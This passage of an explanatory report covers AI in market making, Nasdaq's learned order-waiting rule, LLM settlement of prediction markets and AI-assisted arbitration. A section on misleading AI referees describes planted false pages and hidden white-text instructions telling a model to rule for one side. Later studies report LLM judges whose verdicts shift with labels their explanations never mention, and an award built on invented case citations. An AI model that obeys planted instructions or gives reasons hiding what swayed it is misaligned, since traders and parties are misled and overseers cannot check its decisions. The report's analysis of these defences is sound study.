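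The same paper also describes experiments that suggest the opposite. High prices did emerge in some settings, but apparently only when the agents used the same learning algorithm and started learning at the same time, and even then very slowly. The researchers who ran those experiments concluded that such collusion was exceedingly unlikely in financial markets. But these conditions may be more realistic than they sound if many firms buy their algorithms from the same few suppliers.

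In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) report competition without collusion. They first trained one market maker in a deliberately difficult simulated market, then trained several rivals against it. A profit-seeking rival learned to quote a spread of about 4.2, compared with 5.0 for the original. Another rival, whose reward was the exact opposite of the original's, took most of the trade from a profit-seeking competitor and narrowed average spreads.

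These results are weak evidence that learning algorithms will compete. The fiercest competition came from rewarding an algorithm purely for a rival's losses, which no firm would do. The original market maker also stopped learning before its rivals began, and none of them could see the others' quotes. Tacit collusion would normally develop while algorithms adapt to one another, which this training method largely prevents.

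*Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (Onger and Foscari, 2026) gives a stronger theoretical result and shows why a wide spread proves little. In its model, several market makers quote prices for an asset of uncertain value to a trader who knows the value. The trader buys if the value is above the midpoint of the best quotes and sells if it is below. In equilibrium, the market makers sell at the asset's average value in the cases where the trader buys, buy at its average value in the cases where the trader sells, and so break even.

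If the value is equally likely to be anywhere between $90 and $110, for example, they sell at $105 and buy at $95. If the range widens to $80–$120, they sell at $110 and buy at $90. The spread has doubled from $10 to $20, but nobody is making a profit, so a regulator would be wrong to take the wider spread as a sign of collusion.

Onger and Foscari prove that learning algorithms with "no internal regret" will approach these competitive prices on average, as the smallest allowed price step shrinks and under a further technical condition. Roughly, an algorithm has no internal regret if, over a long run, it could not have earned noticeably more by replacing every use of one quote with some other quote. A market's operator cannot assume that firms already use such algorithms, but could perhaps require them to.

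### Whether anyone enforces a wide spread

Spreads above the competitive level hurt customers whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. In a cartel, each member keeps its spreads wide because the others would punish it for undercutting them. Spreads can also stay wide because the algorithms have learned badly, in which case nobody would punish a firm that narrowed its spreads.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for this directly. They copy a running simulation, force one agent in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compare its rival's next moves in the two versions. The random draws are the same in both, so any difference should come from the cheating. If both firms charge 1.81 and the cheater cuts its price to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has fully matched the cut. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement if it is stronger than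 the response of a firm maximising only its current profit, and if cheating is unprofitable.

They used the test on price-setting firms and on traders with private information, not on market makers. In their pricing game, simple learning algorithms called Q-learners punished cheating by cutting their prices 1.3 times as much as the cheater had. In the trading game, Q-learners reached an outcome 86% of the way from the competitive one to the cartel's, yet they never reacted to cheating, and cheating was profitable. Random noise had made aggressive trades look worse than they were, so the algorithms had stopped making them.

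Small LLMs trained by reinforcement learning showed that similar profits can hide different responses to a price cut. One version had practised against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that undercut it. When each then played against a copy of itself, both earned almost as much as a cartel would. However, the first ignored a 10% price cut, while the second matched it in full. This punishment was fragile, since it appeared in only four of nine training runs and only large cuts lost money. Among LLMs with no special training for the game, one in nine punished a price cut.

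Running the same test on learning market makers would be useful, because a spread above the competitive benchmark, like the one in Cont and Xiong's simulations, does not by itself show that a dealer who narrowed its spread would end up worse off.

An exchange can try to narrow spreads without knowing why they are wide. In *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied a rule that sends more customers to the dealers with the tightest quotes. A wide spread may be fair payment for risk, so the rule acts most strongly when recent prices have been calm. Before the dealers quote, the exchange announces how strongly it will act, and it then shifts a limited share of customers. During an intervention, a dealer who undercuts nine rivals by three ticks (a tick is the smallest price step) gets roughly half the customers instead of a tenth.

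Wu and colleagues trained 20 separate groups of ten dealers and let each group adapt to the rule. They compared the rule with a version that made the same interventions at random times. Timing the interventions for calm periods lowered customers' costs in low-risk conditions in all 20 groups. The average reduction was only 0.040 ticks, in a market where dealers could quote up to seven ticks from the reference price. Costs in high-risk conditions rose, so the trade-off is worthwhile only for an exchange that weights low-risk costs more than 1.38 times as heavily as high-risk ones. In the main experiment, a tighter quote attracted extra customers only when the exchange intervened, so there was less ordinary competition than in a real market.

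Two further comparisons show that dealers responded to the rule only to the extent that the exchange did what it had announced. In low-risk conditions, customers' costs were higher when dealers saw an out-of-date announcement, and higher still when the exchange gave each dealer the customers that another dealer's quote had earned.

### Nasdaq's learned waiting time

The US stock exchange Nasdaq uses a learned rule to set how long an order must wait. The rule does not buy or sell anything, but it controls one of the terms on which others trade.

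It applies to an order type called M-ELO, for investors who are in no hurry. After a short holding period, such an order trades at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices in the national market. The wait protects these investors from faster traders who would otherwise trade with them just before the price moved against the investors. If the wait is too long, though, investors miss good trades. Nasdaq set it at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020. It then proposed a version called Dynamic M-ELO, in which an AI model adjusts the wait for each stock.

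The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the change on 7 September 2023. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023) explains how the model works. Every 30 seconds, the model uses 142 pieces of data on each stock to either leave the wait unchanged or move it up or down by 0.25 or 0.50 milliseconds. Signs of volatility tend to lengthen the wait. The wait starts each day at 1.25 milliseconds and in normal conditions must stay between 0.25 and 2.50.

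The exchange uses a fixed wait of 12 milliseconds, known to everyone in advance, when the learned rule is least trustworthy. This happens when a price becomes unusually unstable. Each time the best prices for a stock change, the system measures how far the midpoint has ranged over the previous three seconds and compares this with a threshold that the same stock would have exceeded for about 1% of the previous trading day. If the threshold is 3 cents and the midpoint has ranged over 5 cents, the wait rises to 12 milliseconds for the next 750 milliseconds, and that period restarts if the instability continues. The 12-millisecond wait also applies when trading resumes after a halt and when the model fails to send a signal.

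Nasdaq trained the model on a simulation built from data for 380 stocks in the first quarter of 2022. In the simulation, the share of orders that found a trade rose by 20.3% compared with the fixed 10-millisecond wait. Mark-outs, a measure of how far the price moves after a trade, fell by 11.4%. Nasdaq (2023) announced an improvement of "over 30%" in testing, which seems to be the sum of these two percentages, although they measure different things. More importantly, the simulation was based on past orders, so its traders could not change their behaviour in response to the new rule.

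#### Why the regulator accepted a model nobody can predict

The SEC conceded that the model's complete details are "not readily intelligible" for most purposes, and that even Nasdaq would find it immensely difficult to predict an exact waiting time. It approved the model because Nasdaq had disclosed the inputs, the goals, the timing of changes and the limits. Investors can therefore know the longest wait the model can impose without predicting its choices. This is less predictable than a published formula, but it is probably predictable enough when the longest and shortest waits differ by about two milliseconds and investors can use other order types.

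One critic, R.T. Leuchtkafer, argued in letters to the SEC that the model would give Nasdaq the kind of discretion a broker has. Nasdaq retrains the model every week, so the same order in the same market conditions might wait longer in August than in May. The SEC replied that an exchange does not exercise discretion when it follows a program whose settings are fixed before the trading day begins. Nasdaq can change the weights on the model's 142 inputs without the SEC's approval, provided the new version does better on the stated goals. It needs approval to change the inputs, the limits, the size of the steps or the fallback. It must also keep every version for inspection, and warn traders if it expects retraining to shift either performance measure by 10% or more.

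Leuchtkafer also questioned Nasdaq's evidence that the model treats firms alike, because the test covered only the firms responsible for just over 95% of M-ELO activity. Nasdaq then tested the rest. Results varied more among these small firms, but each would have found trades at least as often as before. The SEC's account of this test doesn't include the small firms' mark-outs, so it's unclear whether some of them would have traded more often on worse terms.

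On manipulation, Nasdaq argued that the model responds to conditions across the whole market and not to participants' activity in M-ELO orders. This is hard to reconcile with its own description of the inputs, which include the number of participants placing M-ELO sell orders and the number of unfilled M-ELO bids. In a thinly traded stock, a single firm might be able to influence both. The SEC argued more convincingly that manipulation would cost more than it could earn, because the model has many inputs and M-ELO orders accounted for only about 0.12% of the value of US stock trading in July 2023. Keeping the weights secret also makes it harder to calculate a profitable attack in advance, as a miner can with a constant-product pool, though honest investors can't see the weights either.

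In January 2024, Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, said that the exchange would introduce Dynamic M-ELO by the end of March (Basar, 2024, *Nasdaq to Offer its First AI-Powered Order Type in Q1*). If more investors use this order type, the reward for learning to influence its waiting time will grow.

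## Manipulated evidence and AI settlement of prediction markets

A prediction market can pay the wrong people if its settlement, the decision on what happened, is wrong, even when the market maker has quoted fair prices. A trader who can influence the settlement does not need to forecast the outcome. Polymarket and Kalshi, two of the largest prediction markets, rely on people to settle disputed contracts, and researchers have begun to test whether LLMs could do this.

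### How Polymarket and Kalshi settle a contract

Polymarket takes bets in cryptocurrency. Except for some contracts on asset prices, it leaves settlement to UMA, a blockchain system with its own token. Polymarket's documentation describes the process:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the bond, while a correct one gets it back with a reward.
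2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the outcome is final.
3. A challenge leads to a second proposal, which also becomes final if nobody challenges it.
4. If someone does, the holders of UMA's token decide. They debate the evidence in an online chat room for a day or two, then vote over about two days.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a Yale thesis (Kota, 2026), reports that only about 1.5% of proposals are challenged.

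UMA gives more weight to voters who commit more tokens, and voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets, explains that this might produce true answers because each voter wants to end up in the majority, and the truth is usually the easiest answer for strangers to converge on. Voters also own tokens that would lose value if people stopped trusting UMA.

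Hochgürtel, in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, objects that this rewards people for predicting one another instead of weighing the evidence. If voters expect most of the others to make the same mistake, they can expect to do better by voting for it too. Disputes also tend to arise when the answer isn't obvious, which is when the truth is least useful for predicting how others will vote.

UMA's voters fail the stake test because they can bet on the contracts they decide. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA votes had settled over four months. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the outcome, and their votes always matched their bets. A Wall Street Journal investigation found a much lower share, about one dispute in five, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). The matching votes don't show whether these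 voters were honest, because someone who sincerely believes the answer is yes will bet on yes and vote for it, just as a dishonest voter with a bet on yes would.

Polymarket told Barron's that voters lose tokens for incorrect votes. But UMA treats the majority's answer as the correct one, so the penalty doesn't deter a group that can cast most of the votes. That group can be small, since the Journal found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. In June 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that nine token holders controlled half the voting power over a contract on "permanent" peace between the US and Iran. A month later, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

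Kalshi, a US exchange, decides outcomes itself. Each contract names its rules and source of information, and the company applies them, as Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains. Its staff often finish within about three hours of the event, according to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*, and the company may convene a review committee, according to Built In's *What Is Kalshi?*. This is faster than a token vote and makes clear who is responsible, but traders have to trust one company.

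### A jacket and a map

A Polymarket contract that opened on 22 May 2025 asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He had vowed not to wear one until the war ended. In late June, he wore a dark jacket, a buttoned shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. Shortly before the ruling, 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reported that more than $160 million was at stake.

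The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* reports that the BBC and Reuters called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit, but in May UMA had ruled that a similar outfit wasn't one. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that an initial yes became a final no after nine days of disputes. Trading volume reached $242 million, and more than 57% of it came in the last six days, after the contract should have settled. Those late traders already knew what Zelenskyy had worn, so they were betting on how UMA would rule.

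Some traders alleged manipulation, which UMA's co-founder denied. But the contract would have led to a dispute even if everyone had been honest. Both sides were looking at the same photographs and disagreed about what a word meant, so more evidence would not have helped. A clearer rule might have prevented the dispute, such as one that required a matching jacket and trousers, or one that relied on how named newspapers described the outfit.

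Traders put $1.3 million into a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. The contract was to be settled using the online map of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. Russian capture looked extremely unlikely, but just before settlement the map showed a Russian advance into the town. Polymarket paid the traders who had bet yes, and by the next morning the advance was gone from the map. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the possible profit at up to 33,000%.

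The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" but did not say who made it or why, or mention betting. ISW then removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW did not confirm this.

The false edit did happen, but its motive is inferred from its timing, and accounts of the timing conflict. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the advance appeared on the map just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington. ISW dates the edit to the following night.

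The rule was clear in this case. The contract named the map, and the map showed the advance, so even a referee who followed the rule perfectly would have paid the same people. The problem was misleading evidence, whereas the suit dispute was about the meaning of a word.

In a third kind of failure, traders target the referee directly. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2025 contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the US. Traders who held yes waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and turnout was low, then flooded the voters with arguments for yes. A Polymarket employee recommended no with two minutes left, too late for voters to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to yes, and 99% of the final vote was for yes.

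Having staff settle markets doesn't remove ambiguity either. Kalshi ran a contract on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars, to be settled when a major news source published the figure. The New York Times published one number that night and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept to the first number, which fit the rule's wording but was not the correct audience figure.

Such stories can make these problems seem more common than they are. When Astral Codex Ten described these cases, Polymarket was settling about a thousand contracts a month and Kalshi closer to five thousand. But disputes have become more common. According to The Defiant's report on the Bitcoin contract, more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had already been disputed in 2026, more than in all of 2025.

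### Comparing LLMs with UMA's results

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether LLMs with web search would reach the same results as UMA. They collected about 140,000 Polymarket events, found 558 disputed ones, and kept the 259 that had reached a final result. They then had five models settle each event three times under Polymarket's rules and used each model's majority answer.

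| Model | Agreed with UMA's final result | Gave the same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

DeepSeek led Qwen by one contract, but Qwen was much more consistent. The search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer when asked again far more often than the ordinary version did, but it agreed with UMA less.

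UMA can be wrong, so a model's agreement with it doesn't measure accuracy. If UMA gets 10% of disputes wrong, a model that agrees with it 90% of the time could be right in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes. For the suit contract, it isn't even clear what being right would mean. A model that had learned to predict token holders' votes would score very well on this test, but its answers would reflect their prejudices and conflicts of interest.

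The 259 disputes may also have been easier than they sound. Wen and colleagues describe a typical history as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a result. Under Polymarket's current rules, a contract with that history never reaches a token vote. The dispute may have arisen only because someone proposed an outcome before the event was over. The study doesn't report a separate figure for contracts that went to a vote, which would be the most informative one, or how well a simple guess, such as always answering no, would have done.

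The models may even have seen UMA's decision before answering. Wen and colleagues told them to search only for information from before the decision, but did nothing else to enforce that limit. A search about Zelenskyy's jacket could easily return an article with the ruling in its headline. Even if the model then excluded the article because of its date, nobody can be sure that the ruling wouldn't affect its answer. It might take the answer from the later article and cite an earlier one in support. A model's answer may also draw on training data about the event, which no instruction about searching would prevent.

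Ideally, a market would find its ambiguous contracts before anyone bet on them. Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could do this, by showing four of them the rules of 549 contracts that later led to disputes and 549 that did not. The best model sorted 57% of them correctly, where chance would give 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from later events and conflicting reports, not from the wording. That may be partly true, but the word "suit" did cause a dispute, and the models may have been bad at imagining how a rule could go wrong.

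### A panel of three models

Kota's experiment guarded better against leaks. It used 1,189 questions from Kalshi contracts that closed after 1 May 2025, a date chosen to fall after the models' training data ended. A search tool supplied up to ten pages per question and left out anything published more than a day after the settlement date. Kalshi's decisions served as the correct answers, so the experiment also measures agreement with a referee, though one that works from a named source.

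The panel consisted of DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, which the thesis calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results. All three read the same pages and answered yes or no with a confidence between 0 and 1. The best single model, DeepSeek, was right 82.42% of the time. A simple majority vote reached 82.93%, and a vote that gave more weight to confident models reached 83.43%. The weighted vote's gain over DeepSeek amounts to only about 12 questions, and Kota calls it significant but shows no test of it.

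Accuracy varied much more by subject than by voting method. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 66% of cryptocurrency questions and 58% of questions about companies.

#### Why a panel helps so little

If three models were each right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. Kota's panel was right far less often because its models tended to get the same questions wrong. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Llama was wrong on about 19% of all questions, but on 77% of those that DeepSeek got wrong.

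Shared evidence explains some of this. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host the current season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten pages mentioned it, so all three models answered no. Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would pass a certain level. The pages contained only old forecasts, and the models treated the lack of a report as proof that it hadn't happened. A fourth model given the same pages would probably have been wrong too.

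The models can also reason the same way. On a question about a US budget law, the pages implied cuts to Medicaid above the contract's threshold. All three models worked this out but still answered no, because no page confirmed that the bill had become law.

Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and answer again. Accuracy after this debate was only about 76%, and the panel got over 80 fewer questions right than the panel without debate. Most of that gap must have existed before the models saw one another's reasoning, because they then changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Yet the first round was supposed to be identical to the independent test. Kota blames the lower accuracy on confident models talking others out of correct answers, but the changes produced a net loss of only two. The result therefore provides little evidence either way about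 whether debate is harmful. It does suggest that debate doesn't make the models reliable on hard questions, since they were right only 57% of the time when they disagreed at first and then converged.

#### Settling only the easy questions

The panel was most useful for showing which questions to leave to people. The majority was right 58% of the time when the models split two to one, compared with 97.87% when all three agreed and their average confidence was above the median. The second group made up 47% of the questions. A market could let the panel settle that group and send the rest to its staff.

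Accuracy on new questions may be a little lower, because Kota chose the confidence threshold using the same questions that measured accuracy. The larger problem is that disagreement between the models indicates ambiguity, and manipulated evidence may not be ambiguous. The models might well have disagreed about the suit, which would have sent the question to a person. But the ISW map was an authoritative source with a clear answer. Three models reading it would probably have agreed with high confidence that the yes side had won, and the panel would have paid out without human review.

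Neither study tested any of the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes about dates and read contract terms more carefully, so the accuracy figures likely understate what AI can now do with honest evidence. Better reasoning helps less when the named source is false and nothing else in the file contradicts it.

### Misleading an AI that reads evidence

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Kota tested an AI referee against a determined adversary with money at stake, though Kota lists planted sources as a question for future work. Such an adversary could try to deceive the referee in several ways.

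One way to manipulate a settlement is to publish false reports where the AI's search will find them. This should be easiest for obscure questions, where two or three planted pages could make up most of the evidence. In Kota's design, a single planted page would reach all three models. A trader who wants the answer to be no may not need to publish anything, because those models tended to answer no when they found no evidence. The trader would only need to find a contract whose true result had received little coverage.

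Someone with access to a trusted source can alter it, as with the map. Naming the source in advance makes a contract more predictable, but an attacker then knows exactly what to change. If a copy of the evidence is saved at a stated time, the attacker also knows when to change it, and a false entry has to survive for only a few minutes.

An attacker can also hide instructions in the evidence. An LLM receives its operator's instructions and the parties' documents as text, and may mistake one for the other. A web page or uploaded file could contain an instruction to rule for one side, written in white text on a white background so that a person reading it would not notice. Hidden instructions are not always necessary, since the false note that flipped the verdict in *Grounded but Not Immune* contained none.

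Some traders can change the event itself. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words that people had bet he would say. He later described this as trolling. No referee could have corrected the result, because Armstrong had said the words.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of safety against people who choose which contracts to attack. At 97.87% accuracy, a panel that settled 10,000 contracts would get about 210 wrong. A trader who can test contracts beforehand on the model the market uses could search hundreds of open contracts for likely errors and bet only on those, without forging any evidence.

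### Defences and their costs

Waiting is the simplest protection against a briefly altered source. Polymarket paid out on Myrnohrad before the false advance disappeared from the map, so a rule that the map must show the same thing a day later would have prevented the payout. ISW now puts a notice on its map while its staff are editing and another when the day's changes are final, and a contract could count only the final version. But ISW "strenuously objects" to any use of its maps for betting, so markets can't expect it to protect the map for them. Waiting also delays payment to every winner. The contract must also state whether a corrected figure replaces the first one, or it will lead to another dispute like the one over the Oscars.

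Requiring several sources makes an attack harder if the sources are independent. At least two other organisations, DeepState and Liveuamap, publish maps of the war in Ukraine. One false edit would not have wrongly settled a contract that required two of the three maps to agree, unless another mapmaker had copied the edit. Ten news articles that all rely on ISW are effectively one source, just as three models with the same blind spot are effectively one judge. Requiring agreement also creates a problem when honest mapmakers disagree, as they often will near a front line.

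If each model on a panel searched for evidence separately, a planted page might reach only one of them, and the split vote would alert the staff. Kota suggests that disagreement might reveal a planted source even when all the models read the same pages, if one of them isn't fooled. But Kota's results show only that disagreement predicts ordinary mistakes, and an attacker could test a forgery on the same models beforehand.

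Letting the AI answer "not enough evidence" would address its tendency to answer no when evidence is missing. Kota's models didn't have that option, but UMA's own experimental settlement bot can answer that a question is too early to settle. More contracts would then go to people, and a trader who wanted to delay a payment could try to make the evidence unclear so that a contract is sent to them.

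An operator can defend against hidden instructions by removing invisible text and dividing the work between two models. The first model reads the documents and fills in a fixed form with details such as the date, place and reported result. The second applies the contract's rules to the form without seeing the original documents. An instruction on a web page can still corrupt the first model, but it has fewer ways to affect the verdict. The form may also leave out a detail that matters, particularly when the contract is as vague as the one about the suit.

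The market's own price can serve as an alarm. UMA's bot, as Kota describes it, compares its answers with current prices. Yes was trading near zero when the map suddenly showed Russian troops in Myrnohrad, and a mismatch like that is a good reason to have a person check before anyone gets paid. But the price should not decide the outcome, because real surprises happen and traders could then win a bet by pushing the price. A trader who has arranged for a false report can also keep the alarm from going off by first buying enough contracts to make the false outcome look plausible, which may cost very little in a small market.

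## AI arbitration and the parties' right to consent, reasons and appeal

Traders who distrust a prediction market's settlement can bet elsewhere, but a builder whose customer refuses to pay needs someone to decide who owes what. In arbitration, the two sides agree to let a private person decide instead of a court. The arbitrator's decision is called an award, and courts will enforce it.

Unlike a judge, whose authority comes from the state, an arbitrator has authority only over people who agreed to arbitrate. By agreeing, they also give up most of their right to appeal, which is why courts seldom overturn awards. A court can annul an award if the arbitrator ignored the procedure the parties had chosen, but generally not because the arbitrator got the law wrong. So if an AI takes over part of the arbitrator's job, it matters a great deal whether the parties agreed to that too, and how they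 could discover its mistakes.

### What the AI does and what a person signs

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US not-for-profit body that administers arbitrations, launched its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. It was at first available only for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Two arbitration lawyers writing for Law360 (2025) say it was trained on about 1,400 past cases of this kind, supplemented with examples labelled by experts.

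The name suggests a machine that decides cases alone, which it doesn't do. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure:

1. Both parties agree to use the tool. Each submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and law, and the parties correct any errors.
3. The AI writes an overview of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues. The parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator.
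4. The AI summarises and analyses the key issues, and the human arbitrator gives feedback.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, makes any changes, and signs and issues the final version.

The parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can correct the AI if it misreads an invoice, but not if it draws a bad inference from one. There is a reasonable case for this secrecy, since arbitrators normally keep their deliberations private and the parties might otherwise dispute every draft. But it also means the parties can't tell how much of the award is the arbitrator's own work.

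In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion even when it is wrong. An arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may check it instead of deciding the case. The AAA could provide some evidence on this, without revealing any draft, by publishing how often its arbitrators change the winner or the sum in the draft.

### Claimed savings and actual use

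The American Arbitration Association (AAA) claims that the tool cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25%. It attributes similar figures to "early results", but its leaflet gave nearly the same ones a month before the launch (American Arbitration Association, 2025). Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* traces them to early testing. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not produced an award by March 2026, so the figures did not come from completed cases under the new procedure. The time figure also conflicts with another AAA claim, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a saving of 40% to 50%.

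Later in 2026, the AAA extended the tool to two-party commercial disputes. There seems to be no public count of the tool's awards. For comparison, the AAA's *The World's Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions* reports that 580,000 cases were filed with the association in 2025.

Quinn Emanuel attributes the slow start partly to the need for both sides to agree. A party that expects to lose, or that benefits from delay, has little reason to accept a faster decision.

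In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator that one party can use alone. It applies the same AI to that party's submissions and returns a non-binding decision. Either side can legitimately use it to rehearse a case, and a party that loses in the simulation may settle. But the simulator uses only one side's file, so a party that leaves out damaging documents will get an overly favorable forecast.

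### An award that rested on invented cases

In April 2026, the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an award because the arbitrator had apparently let an AI do part of his job. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this is apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award.

Osman, a company that provides accommodation and care for adults, sought about C$1.2 million in back payments from a public health authority. The contract required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days, but notice came nearly three years after the authority had refused to pay. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. Osman and ARIHQ, the association that represented it, asked the court to annul the award, arguing that the 90-day limit was unlawfully short and that the arbitrator had cited cases and legal writings that did not exist.

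The court rejected the first argument. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the court held that an application to annul an award is not an appeal, so even a real error of law would not have been enough to annul the award.

The court accepted the second argument. Quebec law allows a court to annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure. Because the parties had chosen this arbitrator, they had a right to his own reasoned decision, and he could not delegate it. The only authorities he cited for his own legal analysis were invented, and his other citations repeated the parties' submissions. The court concluded that he had probably abdicated part of his role. It considered the defect serious because checking the citations might have led him to reconsider. The parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

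The ruling does not prohibit arbitrators from using AI. According to Arbitration Matters, the court accepted that AI can properly help with research, document review, drafting and translation. A wrong citation doesn't automatically invalidate an award. According to Wolters Kluwer, AI drafting alone would not have justified annulling this award if the arbitrator had verified the authorities he cited.

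Under the two halves of the judgment, a court can uphold an award that misreads real cases but set aside one that reaches the right answer from invented cases. This makes sense if the parties are entitled to the reasoning of the person they chose, but not to a correct decision. However, the court could infer that this reasoning was missing only from the false citations. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such obvious errors. As models invent fewer cases, arbitrators may rely on AI more and leave less evidence of doing so.

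Parties who use the AAA's tool have agreed to let an AI analyse their case, so the judgment does not condemn the tool. Without that agreement, it would be hard to reconcile with professional guidance. Arbitration Matters quotes a Chartered Institute of Arbitrators guideline that advises against giving an AI tasks such as legal analysis or applying the law to the facts if this could influence the decision, and the AAA's AI does both before the arbitrator signs.

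Arbitration Matters argues that parties may let an AI make the whole decision, but would then have "very limited room" to seek annulment. Consent would remove the ground on which Osman won. The courts have yet to settle much of this, and KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes the enforceability of such awards as largely untested.

### Whether written reasons reveal what decided the case

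A losing party can use written reasons to check whether the result follows from the evidence and the rules. Anyone can look up a cited case or redo a calculation, and this kind of check exposed the Quebec award. The party may also want to know what actually influenced the decision, such as the other side's reputation. Experiments with LLM judges suggest that the reasons they give are poor evidence of what influenced them.

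Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six LLMs choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, and briefly explain each choice. The researchers gave each text an invented label, for example that its author was educated or uneducated, or that it dated from 2025 or 1950. They then swapped the labels without changing the texts, and measured the percentage-point change in how often the LLMs chose the first text, and how often the explanations mentioned the label.

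| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift in verdicts (points) | Explanations mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 or 1950 | Answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 or 1950 | Answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Answers | 3 | 46% |

A shift of 30 points means GPT-4o changed its verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates. Explanations can also mislead by citing factors that had little influence. Almost half of Qwen's explanations mentioned the author's ethnicity, although swapping the ethnicity labels barely affected its verdicts.

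Across all models and labels, the average shift was 18 points for answers and 23 for stories. Explanations mentioned the label 10% of the time for answers and 2% for stories. These averages slightly exaggerate the problem because they include verdicts that the label did not affect, where there was nothing to disclose. The models are also old, and none of them judged a legal dispute. More importantly, the models had to give the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have guided the verdict.

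In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether writing the reasons first helps. Five small open-weight models compared two summaries with the same content, one labelled as written by an LLM and the other by older software. After each verdict, the researchers told the model that the labels had been swapped. The models then reversed or changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made almost no difference.

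A stricter procedure worked much better. Each model first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations. The notes were then locked, and the model scored the summaries from them alone. The models revised only 5% to 22% of their verdicts this way. Locking the notes also led to many more ties, which is correct for equivalent summaries. The test probably overstates the effect of labels, since the models had no other reason to prefer one summary.

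Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed a lot even when verdicts did not. This finding deserves less weight because, by their formula, the reported scores would make two explanations of the same verdict less alike than two unrelated texts, which suggests a measurement error.

Models that reason at length before they answer may not be much more open about what influenced them. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted a line in models' reasoning, then asked them why their answers had left out something they would normally include. It reported that the models did not disclose the line's influence.

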